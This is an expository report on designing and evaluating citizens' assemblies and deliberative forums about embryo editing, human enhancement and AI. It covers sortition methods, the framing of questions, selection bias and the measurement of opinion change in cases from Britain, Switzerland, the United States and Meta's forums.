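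| Rights (3) | No discrimination by insurers against "edited" people, limits on private profit, privacy for parents and children | 19–20 |
| Limits (2) | Editing only when there is no alternative, and a clear framework for choosing the conditions | 15 and 20 |

The jurors voted on these online about a week after they went home. Only 20 took part, so the maximum score was 20. The rule that editing should be a last resort scored lowest, with 15. A health ministry would probably most want to explore this finding, because embryo testing already helps many of the same families.

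### What the evaluators found

The organisers invited three academics to watch the jury and survey its members every day. Curato, Parry and van Dijk concluded in *UK Citizens' Jury on Human Embryo Editing Evaluation Report* that the process met the norms of ethical conduct. Jurors found it fair, and most thought it had asked the right question. The evaluators also recorded a suspicion that the wording had skewed the vote towards yes, and a worry that a yes/no vote would polarise the jury.

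Their more serious criticisms concern who took part. Only seven of the 21 jurors had a genetic condition. Nine were parents of someone who did, and five were other close relatives. Some jurors regretted the absence of people who had been visibly disabled since childhood or who had intellectual disabilities. Members of ethnic minorities tried to raise unequal access to healthcare, but the subject got little attention at the tables until facilitators asked the organisers to raise it with the whole group. One participant wrote that "representation doesn't necessarily mean inclusion".

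The organisers disagreed about whether a citizens' jury was the right format. Juries usually recruit people with no personal stake in the issue, who lose little by changing their minds, but these jurors had a great deal at stake. Some cried during the sessions, and a few fell asleep at their tables from fatigue.

The evaluation by Curato and colleagues has two limits. First, it did not examine the meetings of the oversight group, which commented on the wording of the question before the jury met. Two of the group's four members came from bodies tied to the project: the recruitment partner, and a research institute with the same parent company as the organiser. Second, the evaluators disclosed that Curato helps to lead the Global Citizens' Assembly on Genome Editing, to which the jury was meant to contribute.

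### An open subject for a lottery panel

The Swiss organisers posed a very general question. The EPFL AI Center, part of a technology university in Lausanne, planned the citizens' assembly with the University of Geneva and left its design to Demoscan, an association that specialises in such assemblies. Months beforehand, the ETH Board's *Switzerland and AI* described the aim as discussing AI's opportunities and risks. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* phrases the aim as a question about AI in society: "what role do we want it to play?"

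The assembly met over two weekends, and the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes each day:

1. The members got to know one another and agreed rules for discussion. Marcel Salathé, who co-directs the centre, explained how AI works and what data, computing power and energy it needs. Two members of the national parliament then discussed digital sovereignty, data security and regulation.
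2. After an exercise on inequality within the group, the members questioned Salathé again, along with Olga Baranova of the organisation CH++. They wrote down the problems they thought mattered and voted on them, which left eight clusters.
3. The members merged or dropped clusters until five issues remained. Five groups took one issue each and set objectives for it.
4. The groups drafted proposals, and the whole assembly debated them, voted where necessary and edited the text on a large screen.

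The centre counted 20 resulting proposals, some for politicians and some for society at large. They include a federal office for AI, secure funding for research, public education, a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs, a label for work made by humans, stronger copyright, an independent audit body and a task force against cybercrime.

In an exit survey, 39 of the 40 members gave high marks, rating the EPFL team's neutrality at 9.8 and their satisfaction with the final report at 10.4 on a scale that ran to 11. They also left with a more favourable view of AI than when they arrived, and organisers need to measure this kind of change carefully.

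### The subject that disappeared

Before the assembly met, the centre surveyed 734 residents, 63% of whom were very or extremely concerned that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. The EPFL AI Center's *AI, good servant, bad master* adds that 40% put preventing uncontrolled AI among their two top priorities for Swiss policy. Yet none of the assembly's 20 proposals addresses superintelligence. The members came closest in the preamble, where they ask for limits on AI systems' ability to make decisions on their own.

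The level of public concern does not explain why work became one of the five issues, with four proposals, while uncontrollable AI got a paragraph in the preamble. Job losses worried 59% of survey respondents, fewer than uncontrollable AI did. The survey gives some support to the idea that members ranked other fears higher, since hacking and similar misuse worried 81% of respondents and the assembly proposed a task force against it.

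The open framing probably contributed to this. People who are asked what role AI should play start from the AI they know, and 70% of those surveyed had used ChatGPT or something like it. The procedure then favoured subjects that many members shared and could turn into a concrete proposal. A member who feared a loss of control had to get that concern included among eight clusters, keep it in when the eight were cut to five, and think of something Switzerland could do about systems that companies build in California or China, which is much harder than proposing retraining for office workers.

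The choice of speakers may have mattered as much. The four named speakers covered how AI works, Swiss initiatives, sovereignty, security and regulation, but their listed topics did not include loss of control over advanced systems. Some proposals follow the talks closely. In one, the members ask for lasting research funds and name EPFL and the Swiss language model Apertus as possible recipients. The members may well have reached that view on their own, but EPFL was both the host and the main lecturer, and it stood to gain from the proposal. The high marks for neutrality do not remove the doubt, because members could judge whether a talk was balanced but not whether a missing talk would have changed their minds.

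None of this is proof, because there was no second assembly with a different programme for comparison. The 40 members may have thought about superintelligence and decided, as O'Sullivan would, that other problems deserved their time. An organiser could test this fairly cheaply by recruiting two panels from the same pool, giving both the open subject, and adding one speaker on loss of control and one sceptic to the second panel's programme.

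The closed question had the opposite fault. It specified exactly what the jurors were to discuss, so a minister could see what the answer was about, but it also let the organisers rule out enhancement, safety and spending the money elsewhere. For most purposes, it is better to fix the subject and leave the answer open. The organiser names the decision and the technology, and the participants choose whether to forbid it, allow it on conditions they write themselves, or say that it is the wrong question.

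### How a lottery works when most people say no

Sortition means choosing people by lottery. Ideally, everyone in the country has the same chance of a seat and whoever is drawn turns up. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) explains that real lotteries have two stages. The organiser invites a large random sample, and those who are willing form a pool of volunteers. A second draw then picks the panel from the pool.

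The Swiss statistical office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and each person received a letter with a link to the survey and an offer of a place.

| Stage | People | Share of those invited | University-level education | Political left (0–3 out of 10) | Political right (8–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | 7,000 | 100% | not known | not known | not known |
| Replies | 734 | 10.5% | 44.0% | 25.8% | 11.2% |
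| Volunteers | 177 | 2.5% | 49.2% | 27.3% | 6.8% |
| Members | 40 | 0.6% | 37.5% | 29.7% | 8.1% |

Graduates were more likely than others to volunteer, and people on the political right were less likely to, a pattern organisers call the volunteer effect. The centre corrected for it with a weighted draw, setting each volunteer's chance of selection so that the panel would come close to its targets for age, sex, education and politics.

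The correction worked well for education. An unweighted draw would have seated about 20 graduates, and the assembly had 15. Graduates were a smaller share of the assembly than of the people who replied, which may be right, since they were probably keener to reply. The draw changed little for politics. The right made up 6.8% of volunteers and 8.1% of members, or three people, and four would have matched its share of the replies. The left was already slightly over-represented among the volunteers, and its share rose a little more. Each of the 40 seats is 2.5 percentage points, so gaps this small mean little by themselves.

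More people were lost earlier, when nine out of ten did not reply to the invitation letter, and nobody knows their education or politics. The EPFL AI Center suspects that short deadlines put some people off and that others felt they knew too little about AI. Weighting the draw to give more seats to non-graduates who volunteered cannot correct for this, because they may differ from the non-graduates who did not reply. The members also voted unusually regularly, and most had enough money.

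### Equal chances or a representative group

A purely random panel can leave out whole groups. If one person in 50 belongs to a minority, a random panel of 40 will include nobody from it about 45% of the time (0.98⁴⁰). *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) explains that organisers usually guard against this with quotas, which set a minimum and maximum number of seats for each group. *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies* (Assos, Baharav and colleagues, 2025) gives an example for Wisconsin, where a panel of 100 might need 40 to 44 Democrats, 40 to 44 Republicans and 12 to 20 undecided voters, with 30 to 36 of the 100 holding a college degree.

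Quotas conflict with the other ideal of sortition, that everyone should have the same chance of being selected. In the Swiss pool, about 11 of the 161 volunteers who gave a political position were on the right. If a quota had reserved four of the 40 seats for them, each would have had a 4 in 11 (36%) chance, while the other 150 would have competed for 36 seats and had a 24% chance. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) states the general rule that exactly equal chances are mathematically impossible when the pool is skewed and the panel must not be.

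Choosing a panel to meet one quota takes only simple arithmetic, but a typical medium-sized assembly has 20 to 30 quotas. The selection methods in use a few years ago could give some volunteers hardly any chance of being chosen because they had an awkward combination of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) warns that this can exclude a whole group without breaking any quota. For example, a panel may have the right number of women and of young people but too few young women.

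Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, found a way to get as close to both ideals as possible. In outline, their software does three things:

1. It searches for different panels that each satisfy every quota.
2. It gives each of these panels a probability, chosen so that the volunteers' individual chances come out as equal as the quotas allow.
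3. It draws one panel at random, using those probabilities.

"As equal as possible" can mean several things. The best-known version, Leximin, raises the lowest chance of selection as far as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. According to *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024), this makes it easy to manipulate, because it ignores how high the other chances get. A volunteer who guesses which group is scarce can claim to belong to it and become much more likely to be selected. This matters for a subject with organised campaigns on both sides, because nobody can check whether a volunteer is really right-wing or worried about AI. Another version, Minimax, keeps the highest chances down but often leaves many people with no chance at all. A compromise called Goldilocks is designed to avoid both very high and very low chances.

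De Azevedo and Gölz propose a lottery that is easier to explain. Organisers would draw 40 volunteers at random, check them against the quotas and redraw until a panel passes, which makes every valid panel equally likely. Doing this literally would take far too long, so their software uses shortcuts that give the same odds, and it worked for 78 of 86 real lotteries. It also tended to produce more varied combinations of traits than the 2021 method, but individuals' chances of selection are less equal. On a subject as prone to distrust as who controls superintelligence, organisers might accept less equal chances in return for a lottery they can describe in two sentences to the people it doesn't select.

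A well-drawn group can become less representative before the first session if people drop out. Assos and colleagues looked at 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada and found that young people, racial minorities, indigenous people and those with the least education dropped out more often than others. They recommend choosing reserves with these patterns in mind. The British jury had this problem on a small scale. Its organisers wanted half the jurors to come from groups other than white. They drew 24 names in several rounds from 95 eligible applicants, removing four people at random because the draw had produced too many with the blood disorders sickle cell disease and thalassaemia. Three of the 24 then withdrew through illness. All three were Black British and had one of those disorders, and no similar reserve was free at short notice. White British people took 13 of the 21 places.

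### Why 40 people are not a poll

*Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* repeats a common description of assemblies as a microcosm of society. But 40 people are too few to measure public opinion precisely, so support from 24 of them does not show that 60% of the public would agree.

For a purely random sample, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where *p* is the share who agree and *n* is the number of people. With an even split and 40 people, this gives 1.96 × √(0.25/40), or about 15 points, so a 50–50 vote in the room would be compatible with 35% to 65% support outside it. Halving the margin takes four times as many people, and a poll of 1,000 has a margin of about three points.

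The real uncertainty is larger because the formula does not account for the 90% who did not reply, though quotas help a little when an opinion goes along with age or education. The formula also assumes 40 independent answers, but after four days together, members have heard the same speakers and persuaded one another. Another 40 people, equally well chosen, might have reached a different result through discussion.

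Organisers should publish the reasons and conditions first and the vote second. If a government wants to know how many people agree, it can put the recommendations to a proper poll afterwards. If it wants to know whether the conclusions depend on who happened to take part, it can run several panels at once and see which recommendations recur.

### Who is missing

Even a perfect draw covers only people who are alive, live in the right place and are able to come.

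Future people are the hardest case, because decisions about both technologies could bind them. The British jurors asked how parents could decide for a child who might later disagree, and recommended that the child be able to see a record of how and why the parents decided. An organiser can ask two members to argue, for one session, as people born in 2080. Nobody elected those two members either, but this is a modest way to have the group consider future people's views.

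A national assembly excludes people in other countries, although they would share the risks of superintelligence and their countries might receive patients seeking a genome edit that is banned at home. The British jurors discussed this "genomic tourism" and wondered whether international rules were necessary, but did not include the matter in their priorities. Participants could be chosen by a worldwide lottery, though that has its own problems. A national assembly can at least hear a witness from a country likely to bear the consequences.

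Disabled people may be absent even when the subject is disability. Wellcome Connecting Science points out that most genetic conditions begin in childhood and that many leave people less able to speak for themselves. This is a fair reason to include parents, but it doesn't justify having so many more relatives than patients, given that the two groups disagreed about the word at the centre of the question. There were also several practical obstacles. Long days at a table are harder for people who are unwell, and some jurors felt unable to take a break in case they missed a chance to raise concerns they thought were under-represented. Curato and colleagues suggest designing such events together with patients. This is especially important for enhancement, because what one person sees as an improvement may look to another like a plan to have fewer people like them.

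People who refuse the invitation are the largest group, and organisers easily overlook them. Some have no time or no childcare. Paying participants helps with this, and the British jurors received £800 each on top of their expenses. Others think the subject is too difficult or that the result has already been decided. Organisers should state in the first lines of an invitation about superintelligence that nobody needs to understand computers. Calling 50 people who ignored the letter would show which reason is most common.

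Before choosing the panel, the Swiss organisers used a questionnaire to ask how people felt about AI (37% were positive, 31% negative). They could have used the answers to balance the panel, as they did with age, sex, education and politics. Their published comparison does not show whether the volunteers were keener on AI than people who did not volunteer. For an assembly on superintelligence, a quota on attitudes to AI may matter more than one on region. People could give false answers, so the organiser should ask about attitudes before mentioning the assembly.

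### Citizens, patients and stakeholders

A third type of event often goes by a similar name. The University of Edinburgh's *Governing the Future* (2026) describes a one-day "stakeholder assembly" on AI, which the university held on 26 March 2026 with 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. After short talks, 13 groups each discussed a different prompt and wrote policy actions on cards, which the facilitators grouped on a wall. The university turned the results into 16 recommendations.

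Stakeholders bring knowledge that a random panel lacks. The Edinburgh participants, for example, spotted that findings from research on patients' data often don't reach the clinics that supplied the data, and that nobody is sure who is responsible when a doctor follows an AI system's advice and a patient is harmed. Stakeholders can also help carry out their own recommendations. But organisers choose them, and many have their employer's interests to consider.

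The same applies to the host. At least ten of the 13 speakers worked for the University of Edinburgh, which also wrote the recommendations and says they are not a verbatim record. The most prominent recommendation is that the British government set up a permanent citizens' assembly on AI, with the university as its partner. The university's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* correctly explains that such an assembly would choose its members at random. The Edinburgh event did not choose its participants this way. The idea may be excellent, but the government should invite other bids for the partnership. Superintelligence is also absent from these 16 recommendations, so two broad invitations to discuss AI have now led to lists of more immediate problems.

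The embryo-editing jury was something between a citizens' assembly and a stakeholder event. Its members spoke for themselves and not for organisations, but they were recruited through patient groups, and the recruiting charity hoped they would develop a "loud and firm voice" for people with rare diseases. That aim is legitimate, but it does not fit well with the organiser's description of the result as "informed public perspectives", because the jury was not drawn from the general public.

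| Who takes part | Good for | Example on enhancement | Example on superintelligence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens chosen by lottery | Judging what society should accept | May clinics edit embryos to improve memory? | What must a company show before it may continue? | They depend on the briefing |
| People directly affected | Explaining what a decision would mean in practice | What does life with this condition involve? | Which tasks at work should stay with a person? | Strong interests, easily mistaken for the public's |
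| Organised stakeholders | Finding obstacles and working out the details | How would clinics keep a register? | Which records can a company hand over? | The organiser picks them, and they defend their employers |

These groups work best in sequence. For embryo editing, patients could first say what should count as "serious". A panel chosen by lottery could then decide whether to allow editing and where to stop, and clinics and regulators could comment on whether the rules would work. For superintelligence, workers who have already handed tasks to AI could give evidence before the lottery panel meets.

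### Rewriting two bad questions

A question on superintelligence might read:

> Should the government ban dangerous superintelligence until it has been proven safe?

Hardly anyone is in favour of dangerous things, so the adjective has answered the question. "Superintelligence" has no definition, and "ban" could apply to research, to training a system or to selling one. The phrase "proven safe" sets a standard that no engineer could meet for a bridge. It also makes safety the only condition, so a person who thinks that the public should have to agree as well has no way to say so. The answer can only be yes or no. A country that was about to decide on licences for AI developers could ask this instead:

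> Some companies want to build AI systems that would far exceed the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. Parliament will vote next year on whether to regulate this work. Should the law forbid it, allow it on conditions, or leave it alone? If the law sets conditions, what must a company show, who should check the evidence, and who should have the power to stop the work?

This question is longer, but members have days to read it. It includes a definition, a decision and a date. It leaves open whether anyone will succeed in building such a system, and it presents refusal and permission as equally normal answers.

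The enhancement question repeats the jury's mistake in a friendlier tone:

> Are there any circumstances in which parents should be free to give their children a better start through gene editing?

"Any circumstances" makes a no almost impossible, as the jurors noticed. "A better start" assumes that the edit is a benefit, and "free" casts every opponent as an enemy of liberty. The question also lumps the prevention of a fatal disease together with a few extra points in an exam, and it leaves out the descendants who would inherit the change. A fairer version would be:

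> Suppose a clinic could edit a healthy embryo so that the child would probably have a better memory. The child's descendants could inherit the change. Should the law forbid this, allow it on conditions, or allow it freely? Would your answer change if one edit in a hundred caused a serious illness?

The last sentence restores the subject that the British jury had to set aside.

Before using either question, an organiser can try it on a committed supporter and a committed opponent and ask whether each could answer honestly without first disputing the wording. The organiser can also test a reversed version in a small trial. If "Should the law allow this?" and "Should the law forbid this?" produce majorities on different sides of the issue, the wording is influencing participants' answers. If the panel then amends the question, the organiser should publish both versions so that readers can see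 what changed.

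## Running the sessions and measuring what they change

Organisers have to inform participants, keep the discussion fair and find out whether it changed anyone's mind. The organisers of the US National Citizens' Technology Forum on human enhancement did all three in March 2008. The forum is a useful case because they surveyed participants before and after it, and some of the people who helped to run it later published sharp criticism of it.

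### A month of deliberation at six sites

Hamlett, Cobb and Guston (2008), in *National Citizens' Technology Forum*, describe an event that the Center for Nanotechnology in Society at Arizona State University ran with colleagues from North Carolina. Universities in New Hampshire, Georgia, Wisconsin, Colorado, Arizona and California recruited local people through newspaper and internet advertisements. About 350 applied, and the 74 who finished received $500 each. The process had four stages:

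1. Each participant received a 61-page briefing. Researchers at the Arizona centre wrote it, and two outsiders checked the drafts for accuracy, balance and readability. One was a project manager at the Danish Board of Technology, and the other directed a nanotechnology project in Washington.
2. On the first weekend, each group met in person to discuss the briefing and list its concerns.
3. Over the following weeks, all six groups joined nine two-hour online sessions, which they conducted by typing. They drafted questions, cut the list down and put the survivors to five experts. These were a brain-implant researcher, a nanotechnology specialist, a philosopher and two specialists in law and regulation.
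4. On the last weekend, each group worked with a facilitator towards recommendations that every member could endorse, then wrote its own report. The organisers did not try to get all six groups to agree with one another.

The reports still overlapped a good deal:

- All six groups doubted that regulation would be effective, and wanted more public information, including lessons in schools.
- Five wanted fair access to enhancements, priority for treating disease, careful safety monitoring, and both public and private investment.
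- Four wanted ethicists to have a formal part in decisions and the law to protect privacy. Four also raised problems with health insurance.
- Three worried about military or terrorist uses, three about damage to the environment, and three about the right to refuse an enhancement.

When several groups reach the same recommendation, it is less likely to be due to one persuasive member. But these groups had read the same briefing, questioned the same experts and watched one another's discussions online, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among six independent panels would have been.

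### What the participants learned and what they changed

*Creating informed public opinion* (Cobb, 2011) reports that the average score on six factual questions rose from 4.0 to 5.3. Cobb, one of the organisers, also calculated a score that rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones. It rose from 3.7 to 9.0 on a scale from −6 to 12, which suggests that people were guessing less.

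However, people's knowledge scores predicted neither their final opinions nor whether they had changed their minds. One reason may be that the test asked things like what a "transhumanist" is, which has little to do with whether anyone should have a brain implant. Organisers who want to link learning to opinion should test facts that matter to the decision, such as how often the implant fails.

| Opinion, from Cobb's tables | Before | After |
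|---|---|---|
| The benefits of enhancement exceed the risks | 23% | 46% |
| The risks exceed the benefits | 6% | 28% |
| No opinion on risks and benefits | 55% | 3% |
| Supports implants that detect disease early | 89% | 89% |
| Supports sending information to the brain during sleep | 37% | 26% |
| Supports implants that link one brain to another | 31% | 11% |
| Opposes bionic eyes that can zoom in | 14% | 36% |
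| The government should guarantee access to enhancements | 57% | 64% |
| Individuals should pay for most enhancements themselves | 14% | 32% |
| Has at least a fair amount of confidence in business to protect the public | 13% | 13% |

The best-known result of the forum seems to contradict the first row. Hamlett and colleagues report that 82% of participants were at least somewhat certain before the event that benefits would exceed risks, and 66% were afterwards. The organisers probably left people who had no opinion out of these percentages, as they seem to have done for the question about insurance. They report that the share who wanted insurers to pay fell from 74% to 55%, but Cobb's table shows a fall from 40% to 38% of everyone. At the start, 46% were unsure, and removing them leaves 40 out of 54, which is 74%.

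Among people who took a side in Cobb's table, the share expecting the benefits to outweigh the risks fell from 79% to 62%. The number of optimists grew, but the number of sceptics grew faster, so a journalist could truthfully report either that support had doubled or that it had fallen.

Leaving out the undecided also hides a rise in hope. Hamlett and colleagues report that 98% were hopeful both before and after. *Imagining Ordinary Citizens?* (Powell, Colin and colleagues, 2010) includes people with no feelings either way, and on that count the hopeful share outside the Wisconsin group rose from 65% to 94%. Worry also rose, from 40% to 80%.

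Support for guaranteed access hardly changed. It went from 57% to 63% in the organisers' report (64% in Cobb's paper), a difference that was not statistically significant. Among people with a view, it went from 88% to 86%.

Participants' views moved most clearly against devices with no medical purpose, but participants were judging the devices as the briefing described them. Its fictional brain chip, for instance, stopped people sleeping unless they locked their head and upper neck into a magnetic cage every night. A participant who rejected that chip would not necessarily object to improving memory.

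### What a fall of 12 people can prove

If all 74 people answered the question behind the 82% and the 66%, 61 were fairly sure of a net benefit before the forum and 49 were afterwards. We can't tell from this net fall of 12 how many people changed their minds, and the strength of the evidence depends on that number.

- If 12 people became less sure and nobody became more sure, chance is a poor explanation. Twelve coin tosses all land the same way about once in 2,000 tries.
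- If 25 became less sure and 13 became more sure, the net fall is also 12. Coin tosses would produce a split at least that uneven about 7% of the time.

So the fall probably reflects a real change in these people, but the published percentages can't prove it. The two surveys also covered slightly different groups. Cobb's tables generally compare 85 people before with 68 to 73 after, and those who left were mostly white, well-off and highly educated.

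Even a real change in opinion might not have been caused by the forum. The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed that same month, which could have made anyone less keen on public spending, and participants' support for government research on enhancement did fall, from 7.3 to 6.3 on an 11-point scale. People may also answer differently the second time because they have seen the questions before. A control group that answered both surveys without taking part in the forum would have seen the same news and questions. Organisers could have formed a rough one from the about 260 applicants they did not select, but Cobb reports no such comparison.

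Even a control group would not have shown which part of the forum changed people's views. To find out, an organiser can assign willing people by lottery to three groups. The first gets nothing, the second only reads the briefing, and the third reads it and deliberates. If optimism falls by 2 points in the first group, 14 in the second and 16 in the third, the briefing lowered optimism by about 12 points and the weekends of deliberation by only about 2 more.

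Cobb found the learning impressive but concluded that deliberation might not be necessary to achieve it, and that researchers should compare deliberation with cheaper methods. Participants also came away feeling more capable of discussing politics but slightly less convinced that officials would listen. He blamed this loss of confidence on the lack of any link to a decision, since the organisers had promised only to circulate the reports.

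### "The majority decides for everyone"

Powell, Delborne and Colin (2011), in *Beyond Engagement Exercises*, asked the 14 participants in Madison, Wisconsin, what the month had been like. Delborne had facilitated the meetings there. Recordings of 13 interviews survived, and all 13 participants said they had felt heard and comfortable in the face-to-face meetings. Only five said the same of the online sessions without qualification.

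The worst conflict was over what participants could discuss. During two online sessions, people from all the sites raised the environment, health and safety in more than 40 comments and questions. They asked, for instance, what happens to waste containing nanoparticles and how factory workers might be exposed. The moderators repeatedly told them that these topics were irrelevant or too broad, because the subject was human enhancement. A Native American participant from Arizona asked how her people could be heard if they did not want the technology in their hospitals. She eventually gave up, remarking that "the majority decides for everyone".

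The harm done by manufacturing a product is relevant to whether anyone should make it, even though moderators have to keep 74 people on topic. Three of the six groups put environmental concerns in their final reports despite the organisers' decision to exclude them. Powell and colleagues emailed the organisers to ask why they had excluded the topic and received no reply.

Participants also found the briefing narrow. It mentioned only one federal agency and did not clearly distinguish products already on sale from distant possibilities. One woman had believed an expert who told the group not to worry because scientists were dealing with safety. She became more cautious after finding other material online, but by then only the last session remained.

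Most interviewees thought that nobody had dominated the online sessions. Only some participants could type at any one time, and one person said nobody could dominate because "there was no conversation". In the face-to-face meetings, some people kept strong opinions to themselves to avoid a quarrel or save time.

These accounts come from one site, whose members were unusually well educated. Madison facilitators conducted the interviews, so participants may have been kinder about the meetings those facilitators ran than about the online sessions, which other people ran. The transcripts do confirm the dispute over the environment.

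### The search for "ordinary" people

The organisers wanted ordinary citizens, so they planned to exclude anyone who worked for a business involved with the technologies, had invested in one or belonged to a campaign group with a position on them. Powell and colleagues (2010) found that 14 of those chosen said they worked for such a business. One participant called herself a transhumanist, and another had an implant based on nanotechnology.

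The group also differed from the country in politics and education. Only 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of Americans, and 31% had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of Americans. This tends to happen when organisers advertise for volunteers near universities and hardly any Republicans apply.

The critics object mainly to the exclusion rule. They argue that organisers who look for people without opinions shut out those best able to challenge an expert, and then treat the experts as neutral. All five experts at the forum were academics, and none spoke for patients, workers or an environmental group.

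The critics are right about the experts, but an organiser can have good reasons to keep campaigners off a panel that is supposed to reflect the public. It would be better to let campaigners give evidence. The transhumanist could have explained why she wanted enhancements, and someone from a disability group could have replied.

### Briefing people about a future that has not arrived

The two outsiders who checked the 2008 briefing knew a lot about technology assessment, but neither represented people who were strongly for or against enhancement. For a subject like superintelligence, the organiser should recruit at least one committed person from each side. Each writes a page, which the other side summarises. The page's author confirms that the summary is fair before it goes into the briefing. If they can't agree on a sentence, the briefing includes both versions.

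The briefing should also keep apart what has happened, what people predict and what the writer has made up to start a discussion. A passage on superintelligence might read:

> In December 2026, no publicly known AI system exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual tasks. AI already writes most of the code at one leading AI company. Researchers disagree about how quickly AI will advance, and nobody can yet show who is right. Some expect AI to speed up research so much that superintelligence follows within a few years, but they would be less confident if AI's share of research work stopped growing for a year. Others expect a shortage of computing power to slow progress, but they would be less confident if AI completed a research project of several months without help.

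This gives participants something to check later and keeps the experts' estimates separate. If one expert puts the chance of disaster at 1% and another at 39%, the average is 20%, which neither believes. It is more useful to ask participants what they would decide if the first expert were right, and then if the second were. A rule they want in both cases, such as outside inspection, need not wait until the experts agree.

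In sessions on enhancement, the made-up scenes cause most of the difficulty. A memory implant that works perfectly, one that needs new surgery every five years and one that is only ever used for patients with dementia would each start a different discussion, so participants should see all three. The scenes' writer should also say which parts are invented, so that nobody votes against a technology because of a fictional detail.

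Experts need similar treatment when they appear in person. They should disclose who pays them, answer the same main question one after another, and have time to question each other. Organisers can leave one slot open until after the first weekend, so that participants can choose an expert the organisers hadn't thought to invite. In 2008, for example, participants might have chosen an expert on nanoparticle waste.

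### Signs that something is wrong

| Problem | Warning sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted briefing | Participants keep asking about something it barely mentions | Ask outside readers which side the writer favours. Survey participants after they read it and before they talk. |
| Domination by a few | A few people do most of the talking, or their phrases fill the report | Time the speakers. Ask everyone privately each day what they decided not to say. |
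| Control by the organisers | Moderators keep ruling out the same subject | Publish every rejected question with the reason, and let participants overrule the moderator by vote. |
| False consensus | Objections disappear in the last few hours | Hold a secret vote on each recommendation, print dissents, and ask again a month later. |

The 2008 organisers tested for false consensus. In a survey after the event, 81% of participants personally endorsed almost every major point in their group's report, 16% objected to a few points and 3% to many. This is good evidence that few people had signed something they disliked, but the survey could not detect cases where people accepted everything in a report because it left out the subject they cared about.

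Cobb also looked for a polarisation cascade, in which people join the majority because it is the majority. A cascade should move a group's average opinion further in the direction it already leaned and narrow the spread of opinions. On risks and benefits, only the Arizona group's average moved this way, and the change was not statistically significant. The spread narrowed only in the Wisconsin group.

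That is reassuring, but each group had at most 15 people, and fewer had an opinion at both points. One site's result for worry came from just three people. Cobb also warns that participants cared little about the subject beforehand, and that groups might behave differently on a more contentious one. Superintelligence may now be more contentious than the subject they discussed.

### What Americans tell pollsters about superintelligence

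Most of the recent polling is American. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a late September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm. The survey defined superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything. Of those surveyed, 58% opposed companies building it, and 61% thought humans would keep little or no control over it.

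The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows how much people's answers depend on the alternatives they are offered. In June 2026, the institute asked 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels to choose between pairs of policies. One policy was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proves them safe.

| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
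|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Ban or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Without lying, a campaigner could use the first row to claim that nearly two-thirds of voters want a ban, and an AI company could use the second to claim that only a fifth do. In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. However, agree-or-disagree questions tend to inflate agreement, and this one did not mention any downside of waiting.

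A similar tension appears in the poll of 2,000 adults that accompanied the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found majorities for both slow, heavily regulated development and an immediate pause, and these were so large that more than a third of respondents must have supported both. They may have wanted a pause first and slow development later, or they may have favoured any option that sounded careful.

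Other polls ask about AI in general. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% of Americans said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* summarises the network's September poll as showing that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

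These polls all found that most Americans are uneasy and want controls. They don't show what Americans would think of a particular superintelligence after examining and discussing the evidence. The AI Policy Institute paired most of its policy options with the strongest objection to each, but reading an objection in a survey is not the same as questioning experts and arguing with other people.

### Meta's Community Forums

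Deliberative polls come closer. Organisers survey a sample of people, give them a briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. Meta, the company that owns Facebook, has paid for several of them, which it calls Community Forums. According to Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024), the first full one involved over 6,000 people in 32 countries and dealt with bullying in virtual worlds. Two later ones were about AI:

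- In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide AI chatbots, according to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2024).
- In October 2024, 887 people in India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa discussed AI agents, according to Meta.

NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that 49.8% of the 393 American participants in the 2023 forum thought AI had a positive impact before the event, and 54.4% thought so afterwards. That is a net change of about 18 people. Those who saw AI as positive went from just under half to a majority, but nearly half the participants still did not see it that way.

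This forum had a control group, which the 2008 event lacked. In its full report, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) compares the two groups using difference in differences, which subtracts the change among the controls from the change among the participants. If the controls had become 3 points more positive over the same weeks, for example, only 1.6 of the 4.6 points could be attributed to the forum.

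Members of the Swiss assembly also left with a better opinion of AI, while the Americans of 2008 became more wary of most enhancements. These results don't show that deliberation makes people like AI and dislike enhancement, because the events had different briefings and hosts. People in 2023 were also judging chatbots they could try, whereas the Americans of 2008 were judging hypothetical brain chips. Support for implants that detect disease, the most familiar kind of benefit on the 2008 list, did not change.

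Meta also chose the subjects. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) quotes a question from 2024 that began "how should AI agents provide proactive, personalized experiences for users?" This presupposes that they should. A company may reasonably ask people how to design its products, but the answers can't show whether the public wants those products, let alone superintelligence, which neither AI forum was about.

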